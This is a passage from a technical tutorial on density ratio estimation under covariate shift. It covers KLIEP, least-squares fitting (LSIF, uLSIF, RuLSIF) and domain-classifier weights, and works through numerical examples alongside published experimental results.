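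Too large a step can cause a division by zero. With a step of 0.1, the first pass would push A's weight to −0.39, and step 3 would set it to zero. The next gradient would then divide by zero, because A contains deployment inputs. This is less likely with overlapping Gaussian bumps, since neighboring bumps usually keep ŵ positive at a center whose own coefficient is zero.

The problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at an inferior local optimum. The logarithm of a weighted sum is a concave function of the coefficients, an average of concave functions is concave, and the constraints are linear.

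The solution also tends to be sparse, meaning that many coefficients are exactly zero. At the optimum, every bump satisfies

(1/m) Σⱼ k(zⱼ, cₗ)/ŵ(zⱼ) ≤ bₗ, with equality whenever aₗ > 0.

The left side is the gain in the objective from a small increase in aₗ, and the right side is how much of the fixed total that increase uses up. A bump gets a coefficient of zero if its left side is smaller than its right side. This happens often because neighboring bumps cover the same deployment inputs. Once a few of them have raised ŵ there, the gain from the others falls, since ŵ is in the denominator. Bumps with zero coefficients can be skipped, so evaluating the ratio at new inputs takes less computation.

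### The log-linear version

In the version above, each gradient step runs through all the deployment inputs, which is slow when there are millions of them. Tsuboi, Kashima and colleagues (2009), in *Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Large-scale Covariate Shift Adaptation*, replaced the sum of bumps with an exponential:

ŵ(x) = exp(a·ψ(x)) / [(1/n) Σᵢ exp(a·ψ(xᵢ))].

Here ψ(x) is a list of features of the input, which may be Gaussian bumps or anything else, and a is the list of their coefficients. The exponential makes ŵ positive whatever the signs of the coefficients, and the denominator makes it average one over the training inputs. Both constraints therefore disappear, leaving the problem

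maximize a·F − log [(1/n) Σᵢ exp(a·ψ(xᵢ))], where F = (1/m) Σⱼ ψ(zⱼ).

This problem is also convex, because its loss is a linear term plus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is a convex function (*Learning Sparse Structural Changes in High-dimensional Markov Networks*, 2017).

In the Gaussian example, KLIEP recovers the true ratio exactly if the feature is ψ(x) = x and the samples are very large. Then F = 1, the log term is a²/2, and the objective a − a²/2 is largest at a = 1, which gives ŵ(x) = exp(x − 1/2). The maximum value, 1/2, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (Liu, 2026) notes that the objective closely resembles the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which expresses that divergence as the largest value of such a difference over all functions.

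The gradient of the objective, F − (1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)ψ(xᵢ), is zero at the optimum, so the weighted training average of every feature equals its deployment average. KMM is also designed to match these averages, and Tsuboi and colleagues show that half the squared length of this gradient is the KMM objective, up to constants. KMM adjusts the n weights directly, whereas log-linear KLIEP adjusts the coefficients of a function.

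The optimization uses the deployment data only through F, which can be computed in one pass, so the data need not stay in memory. With 1,000 training examples and a million deployment inputs, each optimization step processes only the 1,000 training examples. This suits the common case of few labeled examples and many unlabeled inputs.

The original version has the opposite advantage. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, in *Density Ratio Estimation*, point out that it uses the training inputs only through the averages bₗ, so a very large training sample costs little. (The cost table of Tsuboi and colleagues charges the original version for both samples at every step, but the bₗ never change and need computing only once.)

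The first term of the log-linear objective is a·F, so evaluating the objective, like evaluating its gradient, requires only the stored average. Tsuboi and colleagues thought the objective still required every deployment input, and partly for that reason they built variants that minimize the squared gradient instead. In their timings, the plain version slowed down as the deployment sample grew to a million, while the variants' running time hardly changed. The plain version would presumably have scaled about as well if it had used the stored average to evaluate the objective.

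They also applied the log-linear version to Japanese word segmentation, which means finding word boundaries in text written without spaces. The training data were 13,000 segmented sentences of everyday conversation, and the deployment data were 53,834 unsegmented medical sentences, with about 300,000 features. Covariate shift is a plausible assumption here because vocabulary changes between subjects but the rules for splitting words rarely do. Weighting raised the F score, which combines precision and recall, from 92.3 to 94.5. Without weighting, adding 1,000 manual word segmentations from the medical text to the training data gave 94.4.

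### Near-zero estimates and outliers

The logarithm has no lower limit, so a single deployment input with an estimated ratio near zero can dominate the objective. Lowering ŵ from 0.1 to 0.001 at one deployment input changes the objective by the same amount as lowering it from 500 to 5, although the first change hardly affects a weighted training loss and the second can affect it greatly. The logarithm also makes the optimization slower than a quadratic problem, so Kanamori and colleagues replaced it with a squared loss.

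In the original version, a stray deployment input does limited damage to the training weights. Suppose one of 1,000 deployment inputs lies far from the rest and is used as a kernel center, and the nearest of 100 training inputs is four kernel widths away. If no other bump reaches the stray input, the optimality condition gives its bump a coefficient of about 300. The bump is so low at the nearest training example that it adds only about 0.1 to that example's weight. But a new training example at the stray point would get a weight of about 300.

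The log-linear version can be much more sensitive, because one extreme value shifts F. In the Gaussian example with ψ(x) = x, suppose 100 deployment inputs have a mean of 1, and a value of 1 is misrecorded as 100. The mean rises to 1.99, and so does the fitted coefficient if the training sample is very large. The estimated ratio at x = 3 then rises from 12 to 54. Bounded features such as Gaussian bumps would limit the shift.

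*Trimmed Density Ratio Estimation* (Liu, Takeda and colleagues, 2017) deals with such outliers by ignoring a chosen fraction of the deployment inputs, those with the largest estimated ratios. The algorithm alternates between sorting the inputs by ŵ and taking a gradient step on those not trimmed, and the problem stays convex. Under covariate shift, however, genuine deployment inputs can have the largest ratios, so trimming may discard them. In the three-cell example, trimming a tenth of the deployment inputs would remove only inputs from C, none of them outliers, and lower C's weight from 5 to 4.4.

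### No explicit regularizer

The original method doesn't penalize large coefficients, so the kernel width has to prevent overfitting. The risk is greatest with 100 or fewer deployment inputs, when every one of them is a center. As the width shrinks, each bump can be very tall at its own center and close to zero at the training inputs, so the objective grows without limit. With more deployment inputs, some aren't centers, and very narrow bumps leave ŵ near zero there, which the logarithm penalizes heavily. The width should still be chosen by likelihood cross-validation, which scores log ŵ on held-out deployment inputs.

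The 2008 paper illustrates the effect of the width with 200 training inputs from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and 1,000 deployment inputs with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. The estimate fluctuated wildly with a small width and was too smooth with a large one. The example is demanding because the true ratio peaks at about 29 near x = 2.33, and on average fewer than one of the 200 training inputs lies beyond that point.

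Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues note that one can penalize the squared coefficients, cap the coefficients, or let the average weight deviate slightly from one, all without losing convexity. Tsuboi and colleagues included a squared penalty in the log-linear version. They found this version slightly more accurate than the original and suspected that the penalty was the reason. With text features, the log-linear version needs such a penalty. If a word occurs in the deployment sample but never in training, raising its coefficient increases a·F and leaves the other term unchanged, so without a penalty the coefficient grows without bound.

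KLIEP also does not directly control the effective sample size. Its constraint fixes the average weight but not the average squared weight, and the original version has no counterpart to KMM's cap B. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) treats KLIEP as the natural baseline among normalized estimators. It replaces KLIEP's sum of bumps with a neural network and adds constraints that match higher moments and limit the growth of the squared weights.

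## Least-squares fitting: LSIF, uLSIF and the relative ratio

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) replaces KLIEP's logarithm with a squared error. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama introduced it in a short conference paper, *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, and published a full account in 2009. The squared error makes the problem quadratic, and the unconstrained version, uLSIF, requires solving only one system of linear equations. uLSIF is still widely used. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes it as "one of the most standard methods", and *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) applies least-squares fitting to biased transaction data for Japanese labor statistics.

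### Why the unknown ratio drops out

LSIF looks for the function ŵ with the smallest squared error, averaged over the training distribution:

½E_p[(ŵ(x) − w(x))²] = ½E_p[ŵ(x)²] − E_p[ŵ(x)w(x)] + ½E_p[w(x)²].

The middle term seems to require the true ratio. But w(x)p(x) = q(x), so E_p[ŵ(x)w(x)] equals E_q[ŵ(x)], an ordinary average over deployment inputs. The last term doesn't involve ŵ, so we can drop it. This leaves

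J(ŵ) = ½E_p[ŵ(x)²] − E_q[ŵ(x)],

and we can estimate both terms from samples. KLIEP needs a constraint to stop ŵ from growing without limit, but here the squared term does that.

In the three-cell example, a weight of 1 everywhere gives J = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the true ratio gives −1.43. The difference of 0.93 is half the mean squared error of the uniform weights. The lowest possible value of J is −½E_p[w(x)²], so a lower minimum means the weighting will add more noise.

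Kanamori and colleagues average the error over p because importance weighting uses the weights only at training inputs. Errors therefore count less where training data are rare. For example, an error of 1 in cell C's weight counts a sixth as much as the same error in cell A's.

The same expansion underlies Riesz regression, a causal inference method for learning the weights that turn averages over observed data into averages under an intervention (Hines and Miles, 2025, *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*).

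### LSIF and its regularization path

LSIF uses the same sum of Gaussian bumps as KLIEP, ŵ(x) = Σₗ aₗ k(x, cₗ). The sample version of J is then

½aᵀHa − hᵀa, with Hₗₗ′ = (1/n) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, cₗ)k(xᵢ, cₗ′) and hₗ = (1/m) Σⱼ k(zⱼ, cₗ).

The matrix H measures how much the bumps overlap at the training inputs, and h holds each bump's average height over the deployment inputs. With 100 bumps, H has 10,000 entries for any number of training examples, whereas KMM's matrix has n² entries for n training examples.

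LSIF minimizes this expression plus λΣₗ aₗ, subject to aₗ ≥ 0 for every ℓ. The added term is an L1 penalty with strength λ, and it tends to make many coefficients exactly zero.

For the three cells, we can replace the bumps with one function per cell, equal to 1 inside the cell and 0 outside. Then H is diagonal and contains the training shares, h contains the deployment shares, and each cell's weight is (q − λ)/p, or zero if that is negative. When λ is 0.5 or above, all three weights are zero. As λ falls, C's weight rises first and reaches 2 at λ = 0.3, where B's starts to rise. At λ = 0.2, C's weight is 3, B's is 1/3, and A's starts to rise. At λ = 0, the weights of A, B and C reach their true values of 1/3, 1 and 5.

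Between these change points, every weight is a linear function of λ. The coefficients of overlapping bumps are also linear in λ between change points, so an algorithm can find the solutions for all values of λ, known as the regularization path, by moving from one change point to the next. At each change point, it solves a linear system to find how the coefficients change as λ falls, then calculates how far λ can fall before a coefficient reaches zero or becomes nonzero. This requires a series of matrix inversions but no quadratic programming solver.

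The path algorithm is numerically unreliable. When the kernel width is very large, all the bumps are nearly alike at the training inputs, and when it is very small, many bumps are close to zero there. In both cases H is nearly singular, so the algorithm can't solve the linear system accurately. It then miscalculates the next change point, may release or fix the wrong coefficient, and carries the error into the following step. Since the path runs from large λ to small, the solutions at small λ are the least accurate.

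Kanamori and colleagues saw this happen in one dimension with 50 training inputs, 100 deployment inputs and 30 evenly spaced bumps. In theory, λ decreases from each change point to the next, but the computed values occasionally did not. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of H helped but introduced other errors, which built up along the path. The numerical errors also made the cross-validation scores inaccurate when both λ and the kernel width were small.

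### uLSIF: one linear system

uLSIF drops the requirement that the coefficients be non-negative. The L1 term no longer works as a penalty, because large negative coefficients would lower it, so uLSIF uses (λ/2)Σₗ aₗ² instead. Setting the gradient to zero gives a formula for the solution:

1. Choose up to 100 deployment inputs as centers, and compute H and h.
2. Solve (H + λI)a = h, where I is the identity matrix.
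3. Set any negative coefficients to zero.

With 100 bumps, the second step takes on the order of a million multiplications. Adding λ to the diagonal also keeps the matrix from being nearly singular, so the calculation is stable unless λ is very small. The leave-one-out cross-validation score has a closed form too, so choosing λ and the kernel width takes little computation.

The third step only approximates the solution to the constrained problem. Suppose two bumps overlap, with H having 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it, and h equal to (0.5, 0.25). With λ = 0, the unconstrained coefficients are 1.67 and −0.83. Setting the second to zero leaves the first at 1.67, although it was that large only because the second was negative. The constrained solution is 1 and 0. With λ = 0.25, the approximation gives 0.68 and 0, while the constrained problem with the same quadratic penalty gives 0.67 and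 0. With λ = 0.5, both coefficients are positive and the two solutions are the same.

A larger λ therefore makes the approximation better. So does a larger kernel width, because wide bumps are nearly flat and changing their coefficients has little effect on the shape of ŵ. Kanamori and colleagues derived a bound on the difference between uLSIF and LSIF that falls as either setting grows, but it is too loose to show how large the difference is. With 100 bumps, 200 training inputs and λ = 0.1, the bound is at least 50,000, although the measure it bounds can't exceed about 0.07. Their numerical test is better evidence, because they measured the difference directly. They varied λ from 0.001 to 10 at three kernel widths, and the difference tended to be small when both settings were large.

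Large settings also flatten the estimate, so they aren't necessarily good. In a one-dimensional example with a width of 0.3, cross-validation chose λ = 0.09 for uLSIF. In practice, uLSIF only needs to be close to the true ratio, not to LSIF. The two methods gave qualitatively similar estimates in the example, and the later experiments used only uLSIF.

Instead of the third step, one can keep the negative coefficients and set negative values of ŵ(x) to zero. *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* (2009) suggests this for kernel uLSIF, a version that searches the whole RKHS instead of using a fixed set of bumps. Setting negative values to zero changes the estimate only where it was negative, whereas removing a negative coefficient raises the estimate everywhere its bump reaches.

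### Which weights the penalty shrinks

uLSIF gives each of the three cells the weight q/(p + λ). With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.2/0.7, 0.3/0.4 and 0.5/0.2, or about 0.29, 0.75 and 2.5. The table compares them with LSIF's weights at the same λ. The last two columns show the estimated deployment loss for the model with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, before and after rescaling the weights to average one.

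| Fit | A | B | C | Average weight | Loss as fitted | Loss rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, λ = 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| uLSIF, λ = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| LSIF, λ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

uLSIF multiplies each true weight by p/(p + λ), so it shrinks the weights of rare training cells most. C loses half its weight and A only a seventh. LSIF multiplies by 1 − λ/q, so it shrinks cells that are rare in deployment. A loses half its weight and C only a fifth, and after rescaling, C's weight is 5.7, above its true value. The same λ can therefore bias the estimated loss in opposite directions.

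Regularization biases uLSIF's weights, but it also makes them less sensitive to chance variation in the sample. If only 5% of the training examples come from C instead of 10%, C's uLSIF weight rises from 2.5 to 3.3, while its unregularized weight doubles. If none come from C, uLSIF still gives C a finite weight of 0.5/λ, but that weight depends on the penalty and not on the training data.

The penalty matters even more for outliers. In the earlier example of a stray deployment input, KLIEP added only about 0.1 to the nearest training example's weight. Least squares with λ = 0 raises that weight to about 300, because the stray bump's weighted average height over the training sample must equal its average height over the deployment sample. With λ = 0.1, the bump's coefficient falls to about 0.01, so it has almost no effect. However, uLSIF would also suppress a rare but genuine kind of deployment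 input in this way.

### Weights that do not average one

The true ratio averages one over the training distribution, but uLSIF doesn't enforce this, and the penalty usually lowers the average. Even with λ = 0, the average can differ from one because a sum of Gaussian kernels can't exactly reproduce a constant function.

The scale of the weights matters when we use them to estimate the deployment loss, because the estimate is proportional to it. In the table above, uLSIF's estimate is 0.21 as fitted and 0.33 after dividing the weights by their average, against a true loss of 0.38. This rescaling removes the error in scale but not the error in the weights' relative sizes.

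When we train a model by minimizing the weighted loss alone, multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the best model. Kanamori and colleagues accordingly normalized the weights before comparing the accuracy of different estimators. But their regression experiments minimized

Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + γ‖θ‖²,

where θ holds the parameters of the model f and γ is the strength of a separate penalty. Here the scale does matter. With weights that average 0.65, the penalty acts about 1.5 times as strongly as it would with weights that average one. Choosing γ by cross-validation with the same weights, as they did, lets it adjust to the scale. Someone who reuses a γ from unweighted training should rescale the weights first.

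### The relative density ratio

In the three cells, uLSIF limits large weights by adding the constant λ to the denominator. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, change the denominator in a different way, by mixing in some of the deployment density:

w_α(x) = q(x) / [αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)] = w(x) / [αw(x) + 1 − α], with 0 ≤ α < 1.

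This relative density ratio never exceeds 1/α, because the denominator is at least αq(x). It equals the ordinary ratio when α = 0 and approaches 1 everywhere as α approaches 1. In the Gaussian example with α = 0.5, the relative ratio at x = 3 is 1.85, compared with 12.2 for the ordinary ratio.

The estimator, relative uLSIF or RuLSIF, minimizes the squared error between ŵ and w_α, averaged over the mixture in the denominator. The unknown ratio cancels from the cross term as before, leaving

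(α/2)E_q[ŵ(x)²] + ((1 − α)/2)E_p[ŵ(x)²] − E_q[ŵ(x)].

RuLSIF changes only H in uLSIF's linear system. H now averages the products of bumps over both samples, with weight α on the deployment inputs and 1 − α on the training inputs. *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) emphasizes that RuLSIF therefore keeps uLSIF's closed-form solution and numerical stability. For the three cells with α = 0.5, H has 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on its diagonal, and with λ = 0 the weights are 0.5, 1 and 1.67.

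Including deployment inputs in H also helps when a bump has no training inputs nearby. The bump's diagonal entry in H no longer vanishes, because the bump is centered on a deployment input. In the outlier example with α = 0.5, the stray bump gets a coefficient of about 2 even without a penalty.

Yamada and colleagues don't set negative coefficients to zero, so the estimate can be negative for some inputs. We should replace negative values with zero before using the estimate as a training weight, because a negative weight would make the training loss fall as the model's error on that example grows.

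### What the relative ratio gives up

A relative ratio is easier to estimate because it is smoother, but weighting by it no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the deployment loss. The table shows the exact relative weights for the three cells and the estimated loss after rescaling.

| α | A | B | C | Estimated loss | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true ratio) | 0.33 | 1 | 5 | 0.38 | 35 |
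| 0.1 | 0.36 | 1 | 3.57 | 0.34 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.25 | 81 |
| 1 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 100 |

With α = 0.5, cell C supplies 22% of the total weight, although half of the deployment inputs fall there. More data won't correct this. If the model is wrong in Shimodaira's sense, it converges to the best fit for a distribution between the training and deployment ones. The relative ratio also shrinks differences among the largest weights, so true ratios of 10 and 100 become 1.82 and 1.98. Liu and colleagues avoid this by truncating the estimated relative ratio and converting it back into an ordinary one.

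Shimodaira compromised between uniform weights and the full ratio by raising the ratio to a power τ between 0 and 1. *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023) treats this power and the relative ratio as alternative weighting functions for the same purpose. In practice, using the power requires estimating the full ratio first, so errors in that estimate carry over to the weights, whereas RuLSIF estimates the relative ratio directly.

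Yamada and colleagues compared relative weights with powers of the uLSIF weights in a one-dimensional regression with 100 training and 200 deployment inputs. The training inputs had mean 1 and variance 0.25, and the deployment inputs had mean 2 and variance 0.1. Over 200 runs, the relative weights tended to give a lower error, and their error varied much less from run to run.

They also tested the weights on recognizing activities from an iPod touch's motion sensor. The training data were 500 labeled examples from 20 existing users, and the deployment data were 200 unlabeled examples from a new user. They measured accuracy on another 800 examples from the new user and averaged it over 100 runs.

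| Task | No weights | Relative, α = 0.5 | Power, τ = 0.5 | Full uLSIF weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | 0.803 | 0.889 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Walking or cycling | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.854 |
| Walking or taking a train | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.983 |

Relative weights had the highest average accuracy on all three tasks. The strongest evidence for them comes from the cycling task, where the full weights and their square roots both did worse than no weighting. Yamada and colleagues attribute this to unstable estimates of the full ratio. On the other two tasks, relative weights beat the other weighted methods only by small margins, and the comparison covers only one intermediate value each of α and τ. People may also differ in how they walk or cycle. If so, the relation between sensor readings and activity changes from user to user, and the problem is not purely covariate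 shift.

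## Domain classifiers: turning class probabilities into ratios

A domain classifier lets us estimate the density ratio with ordinary classification software, whereas KLIEP and the least-squares methods each need their own fitting procedure. We pool the training and deployment inputs, label each one with the sample it came from, and train a classifier to predict that label. We then convert the classifier's predicted probabilities into density ratios.

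### From odds to ratios

Suppose the pool holds n training inputs and m deployment inputs. Near a point x, we expect training inputs in proportion to n p(x) and deployment inputs in proportion to m q(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a pooled input at x came from deployment is

η(x) = m q(x) / [m q(x) + n p(x)].

The odds of deployment, η(x)/(1 − η(x)), therefore equal m q(x)/(n p(x)), and

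w(x) = (n/m) × η(x)/(1 − η(x)).

The factor n/m corrects for the class sizes. The table shows the calculation for the three cells, with 100 training inputs and either 100 or 1,000 deployment inputs in the same proportions as before.

| Cell | Training inputs | η with m = 100 | Odds = weight | η with m = 1,000 | Odds | Odds × 100/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20/80 = 0.25 | 0.33 | 200/260 = 0.769 | 3.33 | 0.33 |
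| B | 30 | 30/60 = 0.5 | 1 | 300/330 = 0.909 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 50/60 = 0.833 | 5 | 500/510 = 0.980 | 50 | 5 |

Forgetting the factor in the larger pool makes the weights ten times too large. Rescaling the weights to average one corrects this. Without rescaling, the error distorts the estimated loss and the effect of any separate penalty, as with uLSIF. It is also easy to apply the factor when it isn't needed. Many packages can give both classes equal total weight during fitting. The fitted odds then already refer to equal class sizes, so the correct factor is 1.

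A probability of exactly 1 gives an infinite weight, so users often clip the probabilities, for example to between 0.01 and 0.99. This caps the odds at 99. The weights have the same cap if the classes are equal in size, but with ten times as many deployment inputs as training inputs, they can't exceed 9.9.

### Case–control studies and logistic regression

The idea comes from medical statistics. A case–control study might recruit 200 patients with a rare disease and 200 people without it, so the disease is far more common in the sample than in the population. Logistic regression still estimates the effect of each risk factor correctly, because the artificial proportions affect only the intercept. In a domain classifier, the factor n/m likewise corrects the intercept for the relative sizes of the two samples.

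In the notation used here, logistic regression assumes that

w(x) = exp(a + b·ψ(x)),

where ψ(x) is a list of features, and it leaves the density p unspecified. Statisticians call this the density ratio model. Qin (1998), in *Inferences for case-control and semiparametric two-sample density ratio models*, studied statistical inference for it. Cheng and Chu (2004), in *Semiparametric density estimation under a two-sample density ratio model*, used it to estimate the densities themselves. They proved that when the model holds, their estimator has the smallest asymptotic variance among general nonparametric density estimators.

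Log-linear KLIEP assumes the same form for the ratio but fits it with a different loss. (The logistic loss belongs to a family that includes the losses of KLIEP and LSIF.)

In the Gaussian example with equal class sizes, the log-odds are x − 1/2, so logistic regression on x has the right form. More generally, *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that logistic regression gives the right ratio when both densities come from the same exponential family. The features must match the family. In the earlier KLIEP example, where the deployment inputs had half the standard deviation of the training inputs, the log ratio is quadratic and peaks near x = 2.33. Logistic regression on x alone would give a ratio that keeps rising as x increases, and adding x² as a feature fixes this.

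### Training the domain classifier and the predictor together

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2007), in *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions*, brought the approach to covariate shift, and their longer paper, *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (2009), derives the odds formula as above. They argued that fitting the weights first and the predictor afterwards is only an approximation, because the best parameters of each depend on the other. Their joint model minimizes

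Σᵢ (n/m) exp(v·xᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ, θ·xᵢ) + Σᵢ log(1 + exp(v·xᵢ)) + Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−v·zⱼ))

plus squared penalties on v and θ. Here v holds the coefficients of a logistic domain classifier, θ those of the predictor, and ℓ is the predictor's loss. The first sum is the weighted training loss, and the other two are the domain classifier's own loss on the training inputs xᵢ and the deployment inputs zⱼ.

If the predictor uses the exponential loss exp(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ), each term of the first sum is the exponential of a linear function of v and θ, so the whole problem is convex. Convexity isn't guaranteed with the logistic loss, so Bickel and colleagues start the search from an unweighted logistic regression, which they found to work well.

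Because v appears in the first sum of the joint objective, the optimizer can reduce the total by lowering the weights of examples that the predictor gets wrong. Suppose each sample has 100 inputs across the three cells, each cell has its own coefficient, there is no penalty, and the predictor's losses are fixed at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The joint optimum then gives weights of 0.30, 0.74 and 1.85 instead of 1/3, 1 and 5. The distortion is small when the predictor's losses are small, but more data doesn't reduce it, because all three sums grow together. The consistency result that Bickel and colleagues cite assumes that the true v is known.

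The two-stage version fits v, computes the weights, then trains the predictor with those weights fixed. This works with any predictor that accepts example weights, and cross-validation can tune the domain classifier separately.

The experiments give little reason to prefer the joint version:

- **Spam filtering.** The training data were 1,000 emails from mixed sources, and the deployment data came from nine personal inboxes. The unweighted classifier already had an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy, explained below) of 0.994. With about 1,000 unlabeled emails from the inbox, the joint exponential model cut the remaining distance to 1 by 30% on average. It did slightly better than its two-stage counterpart, while the joint and two-stage logistic models performed about equally well. Weights from kernel density estimates never beat the unweighted classifier.
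- **Computer science papers.** The task was to tell machine learning papers from networking papers, with training papers written before 1996 and deployment papers written later. The inputs had about 40,000 word features. The joint models cut the distance to 1 by 15%, and KMM did far worse than no weighting.
- **Landmine detection.** Training on one minefield and deploying on another, over 808 pairs of fields, every weighting gain was below 0.01 on an average AUC of 0.64. KMM was the best of the methods with a logistic predictor.

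Bickel and colleagues conclude that the two-stage version may sometimes be the most useful in practice, and all the recent studies below use it.

### Small errors in probability, large errors in weight

When a probability is near 1, a small change in it changes the odds a lot. If the classifier gives cell C a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.833, C's weight becomes 9 instead of 5, and the estimated deployment loss of the earlier model rises from 0.38 to 0.62. An equal error in the other direction gives a probability of 0.767 and a weight of 3.3. Errors that average to zero in the probabilities therefore still raise the average weight. In cell A, the same increase in probability raises the weight only from 0.33 to 0.46.

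A much larger deployment sample makes the problem worse, because it pushes all the probabilities toward 1. With 1,000 deployment inputs, estimating C's probability as 0.99 instead of 0.98 roughly doubles its weight, from 5 to 9.9. The extra deployment data still help the fit, but the probabilities need to be accurate to more decimal places.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, derived an exact formula for how much these errors matter on average:

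E_p|w(x) − ŵ(x)| = (1/ρ) × E_pool[ |η(x) − η̂(x)| / (1 − η̂(x)) ],

where ρ is the deployment share of the pool and η̂ is the classifier's estimate. For the error in C with equal samples, the right side is 2 × 0.3 × 0.067/0.1 = 0.4. The left side is the training share of C times the error in its weight, 0.1 × 4, which is also 0.4. At a single input, the weight error grows with the square of 1/(1 − η). The average has only one such factor, because inputs with η near 1 are rare in training.

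From this formula they also bound the average weight error by

(1/(ργ)) × √(Δ/2),

where Δ is the classifier's excess log loss over the best possible classifier, and the probabilities are clipped to between γ and 1 − γ. A classifier with nearly optimal log loss therefore can't have very bad weights on average. The guarantee is loose, though. In the example with γ = 0.1, the bound is 1.1 and the true error is 0.4.

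Mittal and Gupta tested learned weights on 192 recorded movements of a robot arm, for which a fixed model predicts features of the next camera image. They made small movements more common in calibration and large movements more common in deployment, so they knew the true ratio, which ranged from 0.05 to 20 at the strongest shift. They then used 500 calibration examples to build conformal prediction sets meant to cover the true outcome 90% of the time.

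| Weights | Coverage at the strongest shift |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| True ratio | 91.0% |
| Logistic domain classifier | 90.9% |
| Same classifier, weights capped at 5 | 83.8% |

The classifier did almost as well as the true ratio, but the task was about as easy as possible because the classifier had a single feature and the true log ratio was exactly linear in it. Even on this task, the bound guaranteed only 66.5% coverage. The cap made the results noticeably worse because it removed weight from the large movements that dominate deployment.

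### Why good ranking is not enough

People usually judge a classifier by its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For a domain classifier, this is the probability that a random deployment input gets a higher score than a random training input, with ties counting half. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the weights depend on their values. All three classifiers below have an AUC of 0.76 on the three cells.

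| Probabilities for A, B, C | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.833 (correct) | 0.33, 1, 5 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 (too cautious) | 0.67, 1, 1.5 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.95 (overconfident) | 0.11, 1, 19 |

A high AUC also means that the two distributions are far apart and that the effective sample size will be small. If there is no shift, the correct classifier outputs the same probability everywhere, its AUC is 0.5, and the uniform weights it gives are exactly right. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reweights data to recalibrate language models used as judges, and reports both the AUC and the effective sample size to diagnose the weights.

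The values are right on average if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the inputs it gives a probability of 0.8 come from deployment. *KMM-CP* advises against classifier weights partly because they depend on calibration and become extreme where overlap is poor.

A calibrated classifier can still give the wrong weights. Suppose it can't distinguish B from C. Together they contain 40 training and 80 deployment inputs, so the calibrated probability is 2/3 and both cells get a weight of 2, the average of their true weights over the training inputs in the two cells. The estimated deployment loss is then 0.26, between the unweighted 0.18 and the true 0.38, because the model does much worse in C than in B but both cells get the same weight. In general, a calibrated classifier gives each input the average true weight of all the training inputs with the same score.

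A good ratio estimator must therefore be calibrated and separate inputs whose true ratios differ. Log loss on held-out data improves with both, so it is a better guide than AUC.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration uses held-out data to fit a function that maps a classifier's scores to better probabilities. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Either method would largely correct the overconfident classifier in the table above, but could not separate B from C once they have the same score. Isotonic regression can also produce infinite weights, because its top step may contain only deployment inputs, so it needs clipping.

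Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, measured the effect of recalibration where the true weights were known. They used 13,611 dry beans of seven varieties, each with 16 measured features, to estimate a fixed bean classifier's error rate after a shift. In each of 80 draws, they trained a domain classifier on 500 training-distribution beans and 1,000 unlabeled deployment beans, then used the resulting weights on 500 other labeled beans. The default domain classifier was a boosted-tree model, which sums 200 small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

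They shifted the deployment distribution toward beans that were hard for the bean classifier, toward beans that were easy for it, or along a single feature. In each pair of numbers below, the first is the mean squared error of the weights and the second is the estimated error rate. Without a shift, the error rate is 0.087.

| Domain classifier | Hard beans (true rate 0.274) | Easy beans (true rate 0.023) | One feature (true rate 0.072) |
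|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 3.17; 0.193 | 2.05; 0.033 | 3.30; 0.061 |
| With Platt scaling | 2.27; 0.153 | 0.28; 0.064 | 0.61; 0.081 |
| With isotonic regression | 2.81; 0.170 | 0.41; 0.055 | 1.45; 0.076 |
| With early stopping | 2.20; 0.164 | 0.35; 0.055 | 0.35; 0.075 |
| Logistic regression | 2.82; 0.109 | 0.37; 0.066 | 0.09; 0.071 |

Recalibration lowered the weight error in every case but made the estimated error rate less accurate under both the hard and the easy shift. Meghrazi and Li explain that the estimate depends only on the share of the total weight that falls on misclassified beans, whereas the squared error covers all beans. The direction of the change fits the merged-cells example. Platt scaling left the rank correlation between estimated and true weights at 0.68 under the hard shift, so the domain classifier still confused beans with different ratios. Flattening its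 overconfident weights moved the estimate back toward the unweighted 0.087 in both cases. The overconfidence had apparently been offsetting part of the error caused by poor ranking.

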